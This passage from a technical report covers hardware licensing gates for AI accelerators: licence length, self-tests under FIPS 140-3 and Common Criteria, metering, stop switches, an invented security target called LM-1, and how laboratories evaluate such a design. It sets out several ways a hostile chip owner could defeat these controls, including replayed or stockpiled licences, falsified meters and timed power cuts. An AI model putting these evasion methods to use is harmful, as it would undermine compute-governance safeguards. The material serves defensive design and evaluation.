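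Suppose a chip receives a 90-day licence on 1 March that allows version 7. On 2 March the controller publishes version 8, which fixes a flaw, and makes it the minimum for all new licences. The owner can keep running version 7 until 30 May, 89 days after the fix. In the worst case, the chip renews just before the fix comes out, and the owner can run version 7 for the full 90 days. If building and approving version 8 took two weeks, the flaw remains usable for up to 104 days after its discovery, which is enough time for a training run as long as Llama 3's.

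Shorter licences reduce the delay but mean more renewals.

| Licence length | Longest delay after a fix | Renewals per chip per year | Licences per year for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 4 | 406,000 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 12 | 1.2 million |
| 7 days | 7 days | 52 | 5.2 million |
| 1 day | 1 day | 365 | 36.5 million |

If each licence needs its own signature, an LMS key with a tree of height 20 (about a million signatures) would last two and a half years with 90-day licences but only about ten weeks with weekly ones. One signature could instead cover a whole list of chips. A connected data centre can renew licences automatically, and restarting for an occasional update adds little to the hundreds of interruptions a large training run already has. The greater drawback of short licences is that even a brief failure of the licensing service can stop the chips.

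Some sites keep their chips off the internet for security. A courier could bring a licence every 90 days, but daily visits would be impractical. Petrie and Aarne suggest using data diodes, which let data into a site but not out. A chip behind a data diode cannot send the controller a random number to prove that a licence is fresh, so the licence needs another defence against reuse.

The 90-day limit also depends on how the gate measures time. DSC-iTC accepts either a time stamp or a counter that only goes up. If a gate counts operating cycles, an owner can leave chips switched off to preserve their allowance, then turn them on years later and run version 7. A gate that must enforce a calendar deadline needs a clock that keeps running without external power.

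A reasonable compromise is 30-day licences for connected sites and 90-day licences for isolated sites that accept extra inspections. When the controller learns of a serious flaw, it can issue weekly licences until the fix is ready. But it cannot shorten licences it has already issued, and owners would infer from the sudden change that a flaw exists.

### Rules that nobody can withdraw

Forced updates give the people who approve them great power over chip owners. To limit this power, the chip could contain a minimum rule set that always permits some computation, whatever later updates contain and even if every licence expires. Aarne and Petrie compare this rule set to a bill of rights. A state might then accept being outvoted, because its chips would never become completely useless.

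But if nobody can withdraw the minimum rules, nobody can force an owner to accept a repair to them. Suppose the rules allow chips to work in groups of up to eight, and an owner finds a way to hide connections between groups. The owner can let the licences expire and use the flaw on every chip indefinitely. The approvers can publish a fix, but the owner has no reason to install it.

Simpler rules are less likely to contain such a flaw but may permit too much. A fixed speed limit, for example, is easy to build and test. A single accelerator slowed to 5% of its normal speed is of little use for training, but 100,000 of them still provide as much computation as 5,000 at full speed. A limit on group size would prevent this but would require more complicated code that has to be right the first time. Petrie and Aarne see a similar difficulty in choosing how strict the minimum rules should be, since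 generous rules weaken the gate and very strict ones offer owners almost nothing.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Voluntary updates would have this effect, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. A ratchet protects owners from later overreach, but again nobody can force them to install a security fix.

Under a less absolute promise, the approvers could change the minimum rules, but only unanimously and after a public log entry and a long notice period. Owners would have to trust that at least one approver would object to an abuse, but the approvers could eventually repair a flaw. This seems the better choice for a first generation of gates, because Aarne and Petrie expect a minimum rule set to be very hard to build in early versions, and a mistake in an irrevocable one would last as long as the chips.

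## Specifying self-tests

Signature checks can show that a gate has the right firmware, but not that its circuits still work. Memory wears out, sensors get stuck, and a hostile owner can disturb the power supply at a chosen moment. Self-tests are checks that a device runs on its own parts. A self-test requirement should state what the device checks and when, which result counts as a failure, and how the device responds to a failure.

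### The tests in FIPS 140-3

A FIPS 140-3 module must pass some self-tests before it starts operating and others when particular events trigger them. atsec's *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* (2020) lists the first kind. The module always checks that nobody has altered its firmware. If it has a bypass, which lets data through without encryption, it also tests the bypass controls. It tests any other critical functions too, meaning those its security depends on. A gate's developer could name the usage meter as a critical function, but would have to devise the test because the standard has none for meters.

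A known-answer test runs an algorithm on a stored input and compares the output with a stored answer. FIPS 140-2 required these tests at every power-up. FIPS 140-3 lets the module wait until just before it first uses the algorithm, except that it must test the algorithm that checks the firmware before relying on that algorithm. NIST added tests for ML-DSA and other post-quantum algorithms in August 2024, according to its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a record of changes to the guidance for laboratories. A faulty licence checker that accepts every signature would pass a test that uses only a valid signature, so a gate should also test an invalid one.

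When a module generates a key pair, it checks that the two keys match, for example by signing a message with the private key and verifying it with the public key. NIST does not require this test for imported keys. The test would apply to most gates, because O'Gara and colleagues recommend generating the attestation key inside the device so that no outside copy exists.

The module must also authenticate newly loaded code before running it. This load test matters for gates built on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a developer can reconfigure after manufacture. Under NIST's guidance, the load test applies every time a configuration enters the FPGA module, while the integrity test applies only to configurations the chip stores permanently.

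After a failed test, the module enters an error state and stops its cryptographic work. At Levels 3 and 4, it must also repeat its tests at set intervals and keep a log of at least the most recent error. A gate needs repeated tests because an accelerator may run for weeks without restarting. It also needs a longer log that the owner cannot erase, because the owner could otherwise overwrite the record of a suspicious failure by provoking a harmless one.

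### The Common Criteria requirements

In Common Criteria, FPT_TST.1 requires the product to run a list of self-tests and to let authorised users verify the integrity of its security functions and their data. FPT_FLS.1 requires the product to remain in a secure state when listed kinds of failure occur. The developer fills in both lists, so a protection profile for gates should again set a minimum for each.

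| FIPS 140-3 test | When it runs | What it does for a gate | Common Criteria requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware integrity | Before operation | Detects altered or damaged code | FPT_TST.1 |
| Bypass and critical functions | Before operation | Can cover the meter and the stop switch | FPT_TST.1, if the developer lists them |
| Known answer | Before an algorithm's first use | Detects a broken licence checker | FPT_TST.1 |
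| Key-pair consistency | After the module generates keys | Detects a device key that cannot produce valid attestations | FPT_TST.1, with key generation as a trigger |
| Firmware load | When new code arrives | Rejects unauthorised updates | Separate update requirements, with FPT_FLS.1 for the response |

DSC-iTC's profile for security components always requires tests at start-up but leaves periodic tests optional. It also expects known-answer tests at start-up, so a module seeking certification under both the profile and FIPS 140-3 may have to run them earlier than FIPS 140-3 requires. The controller and inspectors should be among the authorised users who can verify a gate's integrity, since an owner's administrator could choose not to report a bad result.

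### Health tests for random numbers

If a gate detects reused licences by putting a fresh random number in each one, the numbers must never repeat, or the owner can reuse an old licence when its number comes up again. Suppose a faulty generator produces only 65,536 different numbers, and the owner has kept 1,000 old licences that each allow a fixed amount of use. Each new request then has a 1.5% chance of matching one of them, and the owner has about a 50% chance of at least one match in 45 requests. DSC-iTC accepts either random numbers or counters as protection against replay. A gate should use both, so that a faulty generator alone is not enough to defeat this protection. Bad randomness can also make the device key guessable, and a counter does not prevent that.

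A random-number generator starts with a noise source, a circuit that turns physical noise into unpredictable samples. NIST's *SP 800-90B* sets requirements for these sources and includes two health tests that run continuously on the raw samples. One is the repetition count test, which raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row:

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉

Here α is the false-alarm probability the designer accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. H is the min-entropy per sample in bits, which measures how hard the next sample is to guess. The most likely value has probability 2^−H, so a fair coin has H = 1, while a coin that lands heads 71% of the time has H = 0.5. The chance that the next C − 1 samples all repeat the first is at most 2^(−H(C−1)), and the formula gives the smallest C that keeps this bound at or below α.

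With α = 2^−20, about one in a million, a source with H = 1 has a cutoff of 1 + 20 = 21. With H = 0.5, the cutoff is 1 + 20/0.5 = 41, because long runs are more common in a less random source. For sources that produce larger blocks, Leidos (2013), a US technology contractor, gives an example with 64 bits of entropy per block. At α = 2^−30, the cutoff is 2, so two identical blocks in a row trigger the alarm.

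A noise source may produce a million samples a second. At that rate, with a false-alarm probability of one in a million, a perfect source with H = 1 would reach the cutoff of 21 about every two seconds. Choosing α = 2^−40 raises the cutoff to 41 and reduces false alarms to one every 25 days. A fleet of 100,000 chips would still have about 4,000 a day, so a single failed test should not stop an accelerator. NIST suggests milder responses, such as withholding output while running more tests, or shutting down only if too many of the last 64 tests failed. It still requires some point at which the source signals an error and stops.

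The repetition count test catches only catastrophic failures, as NIST (2023) acknowledges. It misses a source stuck on 0, 1, 0, 1, which is completely predictable but never produces the same value twice in a row. The second test in SP 800-90B, the adaptive proportion test, counts how often one value occurs in a block of samples. It misses this pattern too, because each value appears half the time. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* also describes a bucket test and a Markov test. The Markov test measures how often neighbouring bits differ, so it can catch the alternating source.

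*The SP 800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs* (Hill, 2024) finds that the standard method of choosing cutoffs produces weak tests for most noise sources. Designers may choose stricter cutoffs based on measurements of their own source, and a gate's profile could require them to. The measurements should cover heat, cold and unusual voltages, because the owner controls the gate's temperature and voltage. NIST recommends testing physical noise sources under several operating conditions and will require it after 31 December 2026.

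### Meters, clocks, sensors and the stop switch

The parts of a gate that an ordinary security module lacks need their own tests. A usage meter can have a kind of known-answer test, in which the accelerator runs a short job with a known number of operations and the gate checks that the meter rises by that number. Between tests, the gate can compare the meter with other measurements. The number of clock cycles sets an upper limit on the operations an accelerator can have performed. Power gives a rough lower estimate, since an accelerator that draws 700 W for an hour while its meter hardly moves is probably doing unrecorded work.

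Power use is an imprecise check on the operation count because moving data also uses energy. If power use can predict the count only to within 30%, an owner who makes the meter miss 20% of operations will go undetected. O'Gara and colleagues list several other quantities that a secure meter could count, including memory transfers, data leaving the chip and total instructions. A false operation count would then have to be consistent with all of them.

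The meter also needs a test of how it handles a power cut. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count to permanent memory at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for one last save if the power fails. If the capacitor is dead, an owner who cuts the power 59 minutes after an hourly save gets 59 minutes of unmetered use, and can repeat this. The gate should therefore test the capacitor before allowing any job. Another of their options is to round the count up at every start, which removes the owner's gain but overcounts honest owners' use after ordinary restarts.

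The gate can test its clock by comparing two independent oscillators and checking the result against a signed time from the controller at each licence renewal. A clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million drifts by about two and a half minutes in 90 days, so a discrepancy of more than ten minutes would be a reasonable failure threshold. The gate should also monitor temperature and supply voltage, because an owner might change them to slow the clock. If the controller's time is later than the chip's, the chip can move its clock forward, but it should never move it back, because an owner can delay the controller's message to make the time look earlier.

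A tamper sensor can fail in a way that stops it from ever signaling a breach. To detect this, a small circuit can imitate a breach, for instance by briefly changing a mesh's resistance, and check that the sensor responds. The gate has to disconnect that sensor from the destructive response during the test, which an attacker could exploit. Testing one sensor at a time keeps the others connected. The destructive response is harder to test, but the gate can measure the charge on the response circuit's capacitor and pass a harmless current through the circuit's wiring.

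The switch that stops the accelerator should have the most direct test. At start-up, before loading a licence, the gate should try to run a small job and confirm that the accelerator does not run it. During long jobs, the gate could pause the accelerator for 10 milliseconds every hour, which takes 0.0003% of one accelerator's time. In a training run where 16,000 accelerators wait for one another, pausing them at different moments could delay the run by a total of 160 seconds an hour, or 4.4%, so they should all pause at the same moment. If the pause fails, the gate needs a second, independent way to stop the accelerator, such as cutting its power.

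### Stopping or slowing down

A gate fails closed if it stops the accelerator whenever it cannot confirm that a job is allowed. DSC-iTC considers this acceptable for security components, noting that a secure state does not require every security function to keep working. The simplest design makes the accelerator depend on a constantly renewed permission signal, so that a failed gate or a cut wire stops the work. The alternative to stopping the accelerator is to let it continue at reduced speed.

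When faults are isolated, stopping accelerators that fail a self-test loses little capacity. If 1% of 100,000 accelerators fail each year and each repair takes three days, the owner loses 3,000 accelerator-days, less than 0.01% of the fleet's annual capacity. Running the faulty devices at 10% speed would recover only 300 of those days. In a large training run, keeping a slow accelerator instead of replacing it with a spare could even reduce total output, because it may hold back all the others.

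Reduced speed is more useful when many gates fail together, for example after a faulty update. If all 100,000 accelerators ran at 10% speed, the owner would keep the computing power of 10,000, perhaps enough for a hospital or a bank to continue essential services. But a hostile owner who learned to cause the failure would have the same computing power without a licence. The requirement should allow reduced speed only if the clock and the stop switch still pass their tests, limit it to a few days, and forbid a second period without the controller's approval.

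The response should also depend on what has failed:

| Failure | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Firmware integrity or signature checking | Stop the accelerator and allow only recovery firmware |
| Random-number source | Request no new licences, but let the current one run out |
| Meter | Charge for the most work the accelerator could have done, then stop if the fault continues |
| Clock | Stop until the controller supplies a fresh signed time |
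| One tamper sensor, with no other sign of a breach | Pause the accelerator and request an inspection |
| Stop switch | Cut the power by the second route |

After a random-number failure, the gate can reasonably let the current licence run until it expires, because it accepted that licence before the failure. This also gives the owner time to arrange a repair. The table assumes that the gate can tell the faults apart, so the gate should stop the accelerator if several tests fail at once.

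### When a compromised device reports that it is healthy

An attacker who controls the gate's firmware can make it report a pass on every test. Self-tests are good evidence about wear and accidents but weak evidence about a competent attacker. Even uncompromised firmware can give a false report if someone has corrupted the readings it receives. O'Gara and colleagues make this point about cryptographic modules, which can correctly process a false input and still produce a worthless output.

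Attestation helps because modified firmware cannot hide its fingerprint if the root of trust is sound and the device key is still secret. But attestation does not reveal a rewired sensor or an attack on genuine firmware after start-up.

Challenges from outside the device test its behaviour directly. The controller might send an expired licence to see whether the gate rejects it, or a small job with a known number of operations to see whether the meter counts them. Because the controller invents each challenge, the attacker cannot store the answers in advance. The gate could still behave properly whenever it recognised a challenge, so challenges should resemble ordinary licences and jobs and arrive at unpredictable times. A harder challenge is a calculation that needs the accelerator's full speed to finish on time. A correct answer on time shows that the accelerator was not busy with something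 else while it ran the calculation.

An inspector can check the work itself by random recomputation. The owner records a job as a series of steps, and the inspector repeats a random selection on trusted hardware. If the owner has falsified a fraction f of the steps and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false step is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If 1% of the steps are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a job of 100,000 steps, that means repeating 0.3% of the work. Different chips may round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to allow for small differences. The owner also has to either give the inspector access to confidential data or run the check inside hardware that both sides trust.

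The inspector can recompute a sample of the recorded jobs to check that they are genuine, but this won't reveal jobs missing from the record. The inspector also has to compare the recorded work with the accelerator's total capacity, using meters and power readings from outside the device. The guarantee processor in Petrie and Aarne's design can check traffic without relying on the accelerator's internal operation, so the inspector has to trust fewer parts. The inspector still needs evidence that the guarantee processor itself is sound, and checking a sample of devices by hand can supply some of it.

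### Test and debug ports

Manufacturers need ways to look inside a chip, load test code and override the chip's normal behaviour. The same access could let an owner skip the licence check or change the meter. DSC-iTC allows no access to debug modes in the finished product, including developer, test, manufacturer and altered start-up modes. A gate should meet the same rule, and its start-up tests should confirm that every port giving access to these modes is closed.

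Some test features are easy to overlook because they don't look like ports. OpenTitan, for example, has a mode that lets firmware write its own data into the random-number generator in place of noise. This helps test the generator's later stages, but in a working gate it would let compromised firmware choose the "random" numbers. A gate that reuses the design should have this mode permanently locked before shipment.

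A complete ban on debug access makes it harder for an inspector to find out whether a broken device failed by accident or was attacked. The manufacturer could allow debug access to reopen only after several parties have approved it and the gate has erased its device key and disabled the accelerator. Inspectors could then investigate the device, but it could not return to service. AI developers also need to debug their own programs, and Petrie and Aarne want a gate to interfere with this as little as possible. Owners should therefore have a separate interface that lets them read performance data and debug programs on the accelerator, but gives them no access to the gate's memory, keys or meter.

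## A worked security target for a licence-checking module

Requirements for an enclosure, updates and self-tests are useful only if they support a clear claim about what the gate does. For a module that checks digital licences, the claim is that the accelerator runs only while it has a valid licence. The example security target below makes this claim for LM-1, an invented module that nobody has built, evaluated or certified.

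### The licence protocol

LM-1 borrows from two designs by James Petrie. The earlier one, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), would add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence would be a small signed file containing the ID of one chip, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. Petrie's example allowance of 10^15 cycles would last a chip running at 1.5 GHz just under eight days.

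After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence and then takes these steps:

1. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the controller's signature is valid.
2. It permanently records the licence number.
3. It adds the allowance to its meter and starts work.
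4. It reduces the meter with every clock cycle. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chip has to record the number before it adds the allowance. Otherwise, an owner who prevented the recording could use the same licence again.

If the power fails, the chip loses the rest of its allowance. Keeping it would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner can't. The chip also needs protected memory for the licence numbers. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, and a chip may have tens or hundreds of them. If each licence uses one fuse, 100 fuses would last about two years with the example licence, and less if the chip restarts often. A chip without suitable memory could instead send the controller a fresh random number at each start and accept only a licence made for that number.

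### Metering and throttling

O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing mechanism into licences, meters and throttling actions, which the chip takes when it has no valid licence. Petrie chose clock cycles as the quantity to meter because every AI chip can count them and a chip may have several clocks to compare. Clock cycles measure time rather than work, so an idle chip uses up its licence as fast as a busy one. That is acceptable for a licence that only switches a chip on or off, but a limit on the computation used to train a model would need a count of operations.

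A throttling action can stop the chip or slow it down. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND in which a GPU falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who buy a licence.

It is hard to slow a chip reliably because a throttle's effect depends on the job the chip is running. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting a resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second. A smaller cache (fast memory on the chip) greatly slowed the stage in which a language model reads a prompt but hardly affected the stage in which it writes the answer, while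 a slower cache did the reverse. A throttle that passes a test with one kind of job might therefore do little to another. The simulations covered running models but not training them.

A large fleet of slowed accelerators would still have considerable computing power, so LM-1 stops the accelerator completely. A complete stop is also easier to test, because any job that makes progress without a licence is a failure.

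### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's later design, described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads thousands of security blocks across the accelerator. Each block checks its own licences and controls a small part of the chip, such as a switch that routes data. The block generates a random number for each licence request and starts with an allowance of zero whenever the power comes on, so it needs no permanent record of used licences.

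The signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which is most of the block's total of just under 40,000. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

Repeats are extremely unlikely with 128-bit random numbers. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every block renewed its licence twice a day for five years, they would use about 3.65 × 10^13 random numbers. The chance of any repeat would be about two in a trillion, provided the generators work properly.

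Communication is a bigger problem. *Embedded Off-Switches* estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and acknowledges that this may worry operators of isolated data centres, since outgoing data could carry secrets. But 10 kilobytes is enough for only about 600 blocks, and a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes at each renewal. If each block needed its own signature, 100,000 such chips renewing once a day would require a billion signatures a day.

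### Three possible targets of evaluation

A licensing mechanism could use many small blocks, one enclosed processor, or the performance counters that accelerators already have, and a laboratory would evaluate something very different in each case.

| Design | What the laboratory has to examine | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small blocks | One block in detail, and the layout of the whole accelerator | An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks | Hard to show that no useful computation avoids them |
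| One enclosed processor | The processor, its enclosure and its connection to the accelerator | Similar to products that laboratories already evaluate | One successful attack opens the gate |
| Reused performance counters | The counters and all firmware that can change them | Already present in chips such as the H100 | The owner may be able to change the count |

The case for using many blocks is that a physical attack on any of them can damage the chip. Suppose an attacker can disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. If they have to disable all 10,000 blocks, their chance of keeping the chip working is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

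This calculation assumes the attacker must defeat each block separately. If every block has the same mistake in its licence checker, one software attack may work on all of them. *Embedded Off-Switches* therefore suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no public-key cryptography or no cryptography at all. The laboratory would then have to evaluate each design.

Ansari suggests reusing counters in the near term for domestic regulation, where companies cooperate, and enclosed processors for international verification. LM-1 is an enclosed processor because that makes its boundary easiest to draw.

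### The core of the draft

The main statements in LM-1's security target are as follows:

> The target of evaluation is LM-1, hardware revision A with firmware 1.0. It consists of a security processor, its memory and a usage meter, in a tamper-responsive enclosure on the accelerator's board. It does not include the accelerator. LM-1 shall send the accelerator a permission signal only while it has an unused allowance from a valid licence. A valid licence contains LM-1's device ID, the random number from its latest request, a new licence number, an allowance of 10^15 clock cycles, and signatures made with at least three of five authorised keys. The attacker is the accelerator's owner, who has High attack potential, unlimited access and 20 spare boards.

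A security target also needs a rationale, which links each threat to an objective and each objective to functional requirements. Google's *Titan H1D3 Secure Microcontroller with Crypto Library v1.5.2 Security Target Lite* (2025) is a useful model. Titan H1D3 is a security chip for phones, servers and personal computers. One policy requires the chip to run only authentic software and not return to an earlier version. Google derives two objectives from this policy, one for the chip and one for its surroundings, and links the chip's objective to eight functional requirements.

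The objective for the surroundings requires whoever supplies the software to use a dedicated area of memory; otherwise, the chip will not prevent rollback. This is reasonable for Titan because only Google's own staff write its software. If a gate's owner supplied the software, the same requirement would leave the gate without rollback protection.

### From threats to tests

The table applies the same method to LM-1. The codes are the names of requirements in the Common Criteria catalogue.

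| Threat | Objective | Functional requirement | Test | Remaining assumption | Standard or new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged licence | Accept only the controller's licences | Verify the signatures (FCS_COP.1) | Alter each field of a valid licence, and induce faults during the check | The signature scheme remains secure | Standard |
| Replayed licence | Accept each licence only once | Reject old random numbers and licence numbers (FPT_RPL.1) | Resubmit used licences, including after restarts | The enclosure protects the stored licence number | Standard |
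| Transferred licence | Accept only licences for this module | Compare the device ID (FDP_ACF.1) | Give each of 20 modules the others' licences | Every module has a different ID | Standard |
| Stockpiled licences | Limit how much use an owner can save up | Allow one open request, and cap the meter at two licences (FRU_RSA.1) | Request 100 licences in a row and submit them all | The controller accepts that a paused accelerator keeps its allowance | Standard |
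| Falsified meter | Never undercount by more than 1% | Compare the accelerator's clock with a separate one and charge for the higher reading | Run jobs of known length at unusual voltages and temperatures | The accelerator's clock signal reaches LM-1 unaltered | New |
| Loss of power | Restart with no allowance and no reusable licence | Return to a secure state (FPT_FLS.1) | Cut the power at 1,000 moments, including just before and after LM-1 records a licence | The controller can replace lost licences quickly | Standard |
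| Theft of an issuer's key | Prevent one stolen key from licensing a chip | Require three different keys, and let any four signers replace the fifth key | Sign with two keys, sign three times with one key, and try a replaced key | No thief holds three keys at once | New |

Stockpiling is a threat because an owner could save licences to use after the controller stops issuing them. Under Petrie's firmware design, before issuing more licences, the controller could ask for attestation that a chip has used its old ones. LM-1 makes this unnecessary, because each new licence request invalidates any unused licence from an earlier request.

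The standard catalogue provides for a quota on use, but it contains no requirement that a meter stay accurate when the owner interferes with it. If two of a chip's meters disagree, Petrie would discard the chip's remaining allowance, so an honest owner with a faulty clock could lose almost eight days of paid use. LM-1 instead deducts the higher reading from the allowance. An attacker still gains nothing by slowing one clock but could avoid detection by slowing both, so the laboratory should test that too.

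An author could express the three-key rule using FDP_ACF.1, the catalogue's general requirement for access control. A new requirement would be better because it would also specify how to replace a stolen key and how to count signatures, so laboratories would test every product the same way.

Petrie's two designs handle a stolen key differently. In the firmware design, the controller's public key is part of the firmware, so an update can replace it, but anyone who can sign firmware can also install their own key. The embedded design fixes the public key permanently in the silicon, which prevents this substitution but makes a stolen key impossible to revoke on existing chips. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests limiting the damage by giving each batch of chips a different key. LM-1 allows replacement because its keys may need to last as long as the accelerator. Firmware updates must therefore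 require at least as many signers as key replacements, or an attacker could use an update to replace a key with fewer signatures.

### The assurance level

LM-1 claims EAL4 with three additions:

- AVA_VAN.5, the highest level of vulnerability analysis
- ATE_DPT.2, which requires more detailed testing of the security functions
- ALC_DVS.2, which requires evidence that security at the development sites is sufficient

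Google claims the same combination for Titan, so it is a realistic level for a security chip.

VAN.5 is necessary because the owner is the attacker and may be well funded. The main adversary in *Embedded Off-Switches* is a secret, non-state project with $1 billion that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Even a tenth of that budget would be $10,000 per chip for 10,000 chips.

EAL4 is the lowest level that includes all the design documents and source code that VAN.5 requires. A higher level would require more documentation and formal modelling but would not raise the attack potential LM-1 has to resist. A mathematical model of the security policy, which is part of EAL6, may still be worth adding. LM-1's licence rules depend on only a few values, mainly the current random number, the last licence number and the remaining allowance, so the developer could probably prove that no sequence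 of messages and power cuts lets a licence count twice.

The draft does not claim conformance to any protection profile. DSC-iTC's profile for security components does not allow the new requirements. The security-chip profile that Google uses allows additions, and Google made several, but the profile excludes software that customers load onto the chip from the target. If the licence checker were such software, the certificate would not cover it.

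### An assumption that carries too much weight

One way to check a draft is to suppose each assumption in turn is false and see what fails. If two modules accidentally have the same ID, little happens, because each licence also contains a random number from one module. If a thief obtains three signing keys, they can license any chip, but four signers can still replace the stolen keys one at a time. If the controller cannot replace lost licences quickly, honest owners lose computing time, but nobody gains unlicensed use.

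The most serious problem is that the draft assumes, without listing it in the table, that the accelerator stops when LM-1's permission signal does. LM-1 controls only that signal, so if the assumption is wrong, LM-1 can reject every forged licence while the accelerator keeps working. LM-1 would pass all seven tests even if the laboratory replaced the accelerator with a lamp and its clock with a signal generator.

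The sources for LM-1 also do not settle this part. Petrie lists a disabled halting mechanism as a possible attack but says only that the defences depend on the implementation. O'Gara and colleagues call for more research on how owners might get around throttling. Ma and colleagues consider attackers with physical access to the chip but assume these attackers cannot alter its hardware. DSC-iTC's profile does not help either, because it assumes the device's owner is trustworthy.

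The draft should therefore replace the assumption with a requirement:

> The accelerator shall compute only while it receives fresh, authenticated permission messages from its paired LM-1 module. LM-1 shall send a message every second, and the accelerator shall return an authenticated count of its clock cycles. If no valid message arrives for two seconds, the accelerator shall stop. The owner shall be unable to prevent this by cutting or replacing the connection, replaying messages, or pairing the accelerator with another module.

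The returned count also makes it unnecessary to assume that the clock signal reaches LM-1 unaltered. The two-second limit allows for one lost message. The 16,000 accelerators in a training run would receive 1.4 billion messages a day, so without that allowance, losing one message in a billion would stop an accelerator about once a day.

The new requirement makes the target of evaluation larger and more expensive. The target now includes the circuits in the accelerator that check the messages, count cycles and stop the work. The accelerator also holds a secret key for its connection to LM-1, so the enclosure has to protect both chips. The accelerator's manufacturer has to help with the design and give the laboratory access to it, and the certificate applies only to LM-1 with that particular accelerator.

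The laboratory also needs new tests. It should cut, delay and replay the connection, swap modules between the 20 boards, and try to run jobs that use only part of the accelerator. The last test is needed because a stop circuit might halt most of the chip but leave enough running to be useful. One way to prevent this, suggested by Petrie's embedded design, is to put several small stop circuits on every path that data can take through the chip. An auditor would then have to check the accelerator's layout for paths without these circuits.

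## Evaluating the design in a laboratory

Once a gate has a security target such as LM-1's, a laboratory must check whether the developer's claims are true. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the laboratory reads the documents, sets up the product, tests it and tries to break it. The developer supplies evidence at every stage, and the public sees little of it.

Patel sorts the ways evaluations go wrong into nine classes. E1 to E8 arise during the evaluation, and E9 concerns changes after certification.

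| Stage | What a gate's developer supplies | What the public sees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the security target | The security target | The security target, sometimes shortened | Wrong boundary (E1), or a profile the product cannot meet (E2) |
| Examine the design | Interface descriptions, source code, circuit description, list of components | Usually nothing | Weak evidence (E4), or cryptography the developer does not fully understand (E5) |
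| Set up the product | Sample devices and instructions | Often the instructions | Instructions that do not lead to the certified configuration (E8) |
| Test the functions | Test versions, tools and the developer's own results | A summary at most | False claims (E3) or uneven testing (E6) |
| Search for weaknesses and attack | Spare devices and answers to questions | Very little | A shallow search (E7) |
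| Report and review | Corrections | The certification report and certificate | Evidence that does not support the verdict (E4) |

The classes come from public records and from Patel's work on network and server products at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. The study does not estimate how often each failure happens. A laboratory that attacks tamper-responsive enclosures would also face problems that did not come up in Patel's work.

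### The security target and the design

The evaluator first checks that the security target's threats, objectives and requirements are consistent with each other. If the boundary is too wide (E1), the developer has to supply documents about parts that another company made. LM-1 has this problem because its boundary includes stop circuits inside the accelerator. Its developer should get the accelerator manufacturer's written agreement to supply documents and samples before hiring a laboratory.

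If the boundary is too narrow, the certificate leaves out functions that buyers rely on. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network camera with a Norwegian certificate. Its evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface.

A developer may also choose a protection profile that the product cannot meet (E2), for example because the profile requires a local audit log and the device has none. The evaluation then has to wait for new firmware or, for a gate, possibly a new chip.

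For the design stage, LM-1's developer would have to describe every interface through which a licence, an update, a clock signal or power reaches the module. Patel finds that developers sometimes assemble such descriptions from datasheets, which cover a product's purpose but not how its interfaces behave (E4). The developer would also have to show that the version number in the documents refers to the exact firmware on the test devices.

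DSC-iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2024), a manual for laboratories that use the group's profile, adds three documents. One lists every hardware and software component with its version, another describes how the device manages its keys, and the third analyses its source of random numbers.

### Setting up the product

The evaluator follows the developer's instructions to put a new device into the certified configuration. Patel reports missing steps, menus that no longer exist and settings that disappear after a restart (E8). Sometimes only a factory reset helps.

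Another weakness of a gate's instructions is that the owner has to follow them. If the certified configuration depends on the owner choosing the right settings, a hostile owner will choose others. A gate should therefore leave the factory in its certified configuration and offer no setting that weakens it. Patel also recommends a command that reports whether a device is still in that configuration. A gate could include this status in its attestation, so the controller would not have to ask the owner.

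### Refusing for the right reason

Functional tests compare the product with the developer's claims. Developers often copy claims from an older product or a specification sheet, so a security target may list twelve sets of encryption algorithms when the device offers only nine (E3). Testing also tends to be less thorough where it is harder (E6). Nobody can break a noise source from outside the chip, for example, so the laboratory may need a special version of the firmware that imitates the failure. DSC-iTC requires the evaluator to explain why the unmodified product is no less secure than the test version, and to confirm that test tools do what they report.

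A gate's main purpose is to refuse, and a refusal is harder to document than a success. The laboratory can record the job if the accelerator runs with a valid licence, but if it does not run, the reason may be invisible. Patel compares this to typing a wrong password over an encrypted connection, where a recording shows that the device closed the connection but not why. A gate may refuse a bad licence for an unrelated reason, so a refusal does not prove that the check the laboratory meant to test exists.

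One test in LM-1's test plan would not detect a missing device ID check. To test whether a module accepts licences for other modules, the laboratory gives each of 20 modules the others' licences. But every licence also contains the random number from one module's latest request, so a module would refuse the others' licences because that number didn't match, even if its developer had forgotten to check the device ID. The missing check would matter if a faulty generator gave two modules the same random number, because one licence would then work on both.

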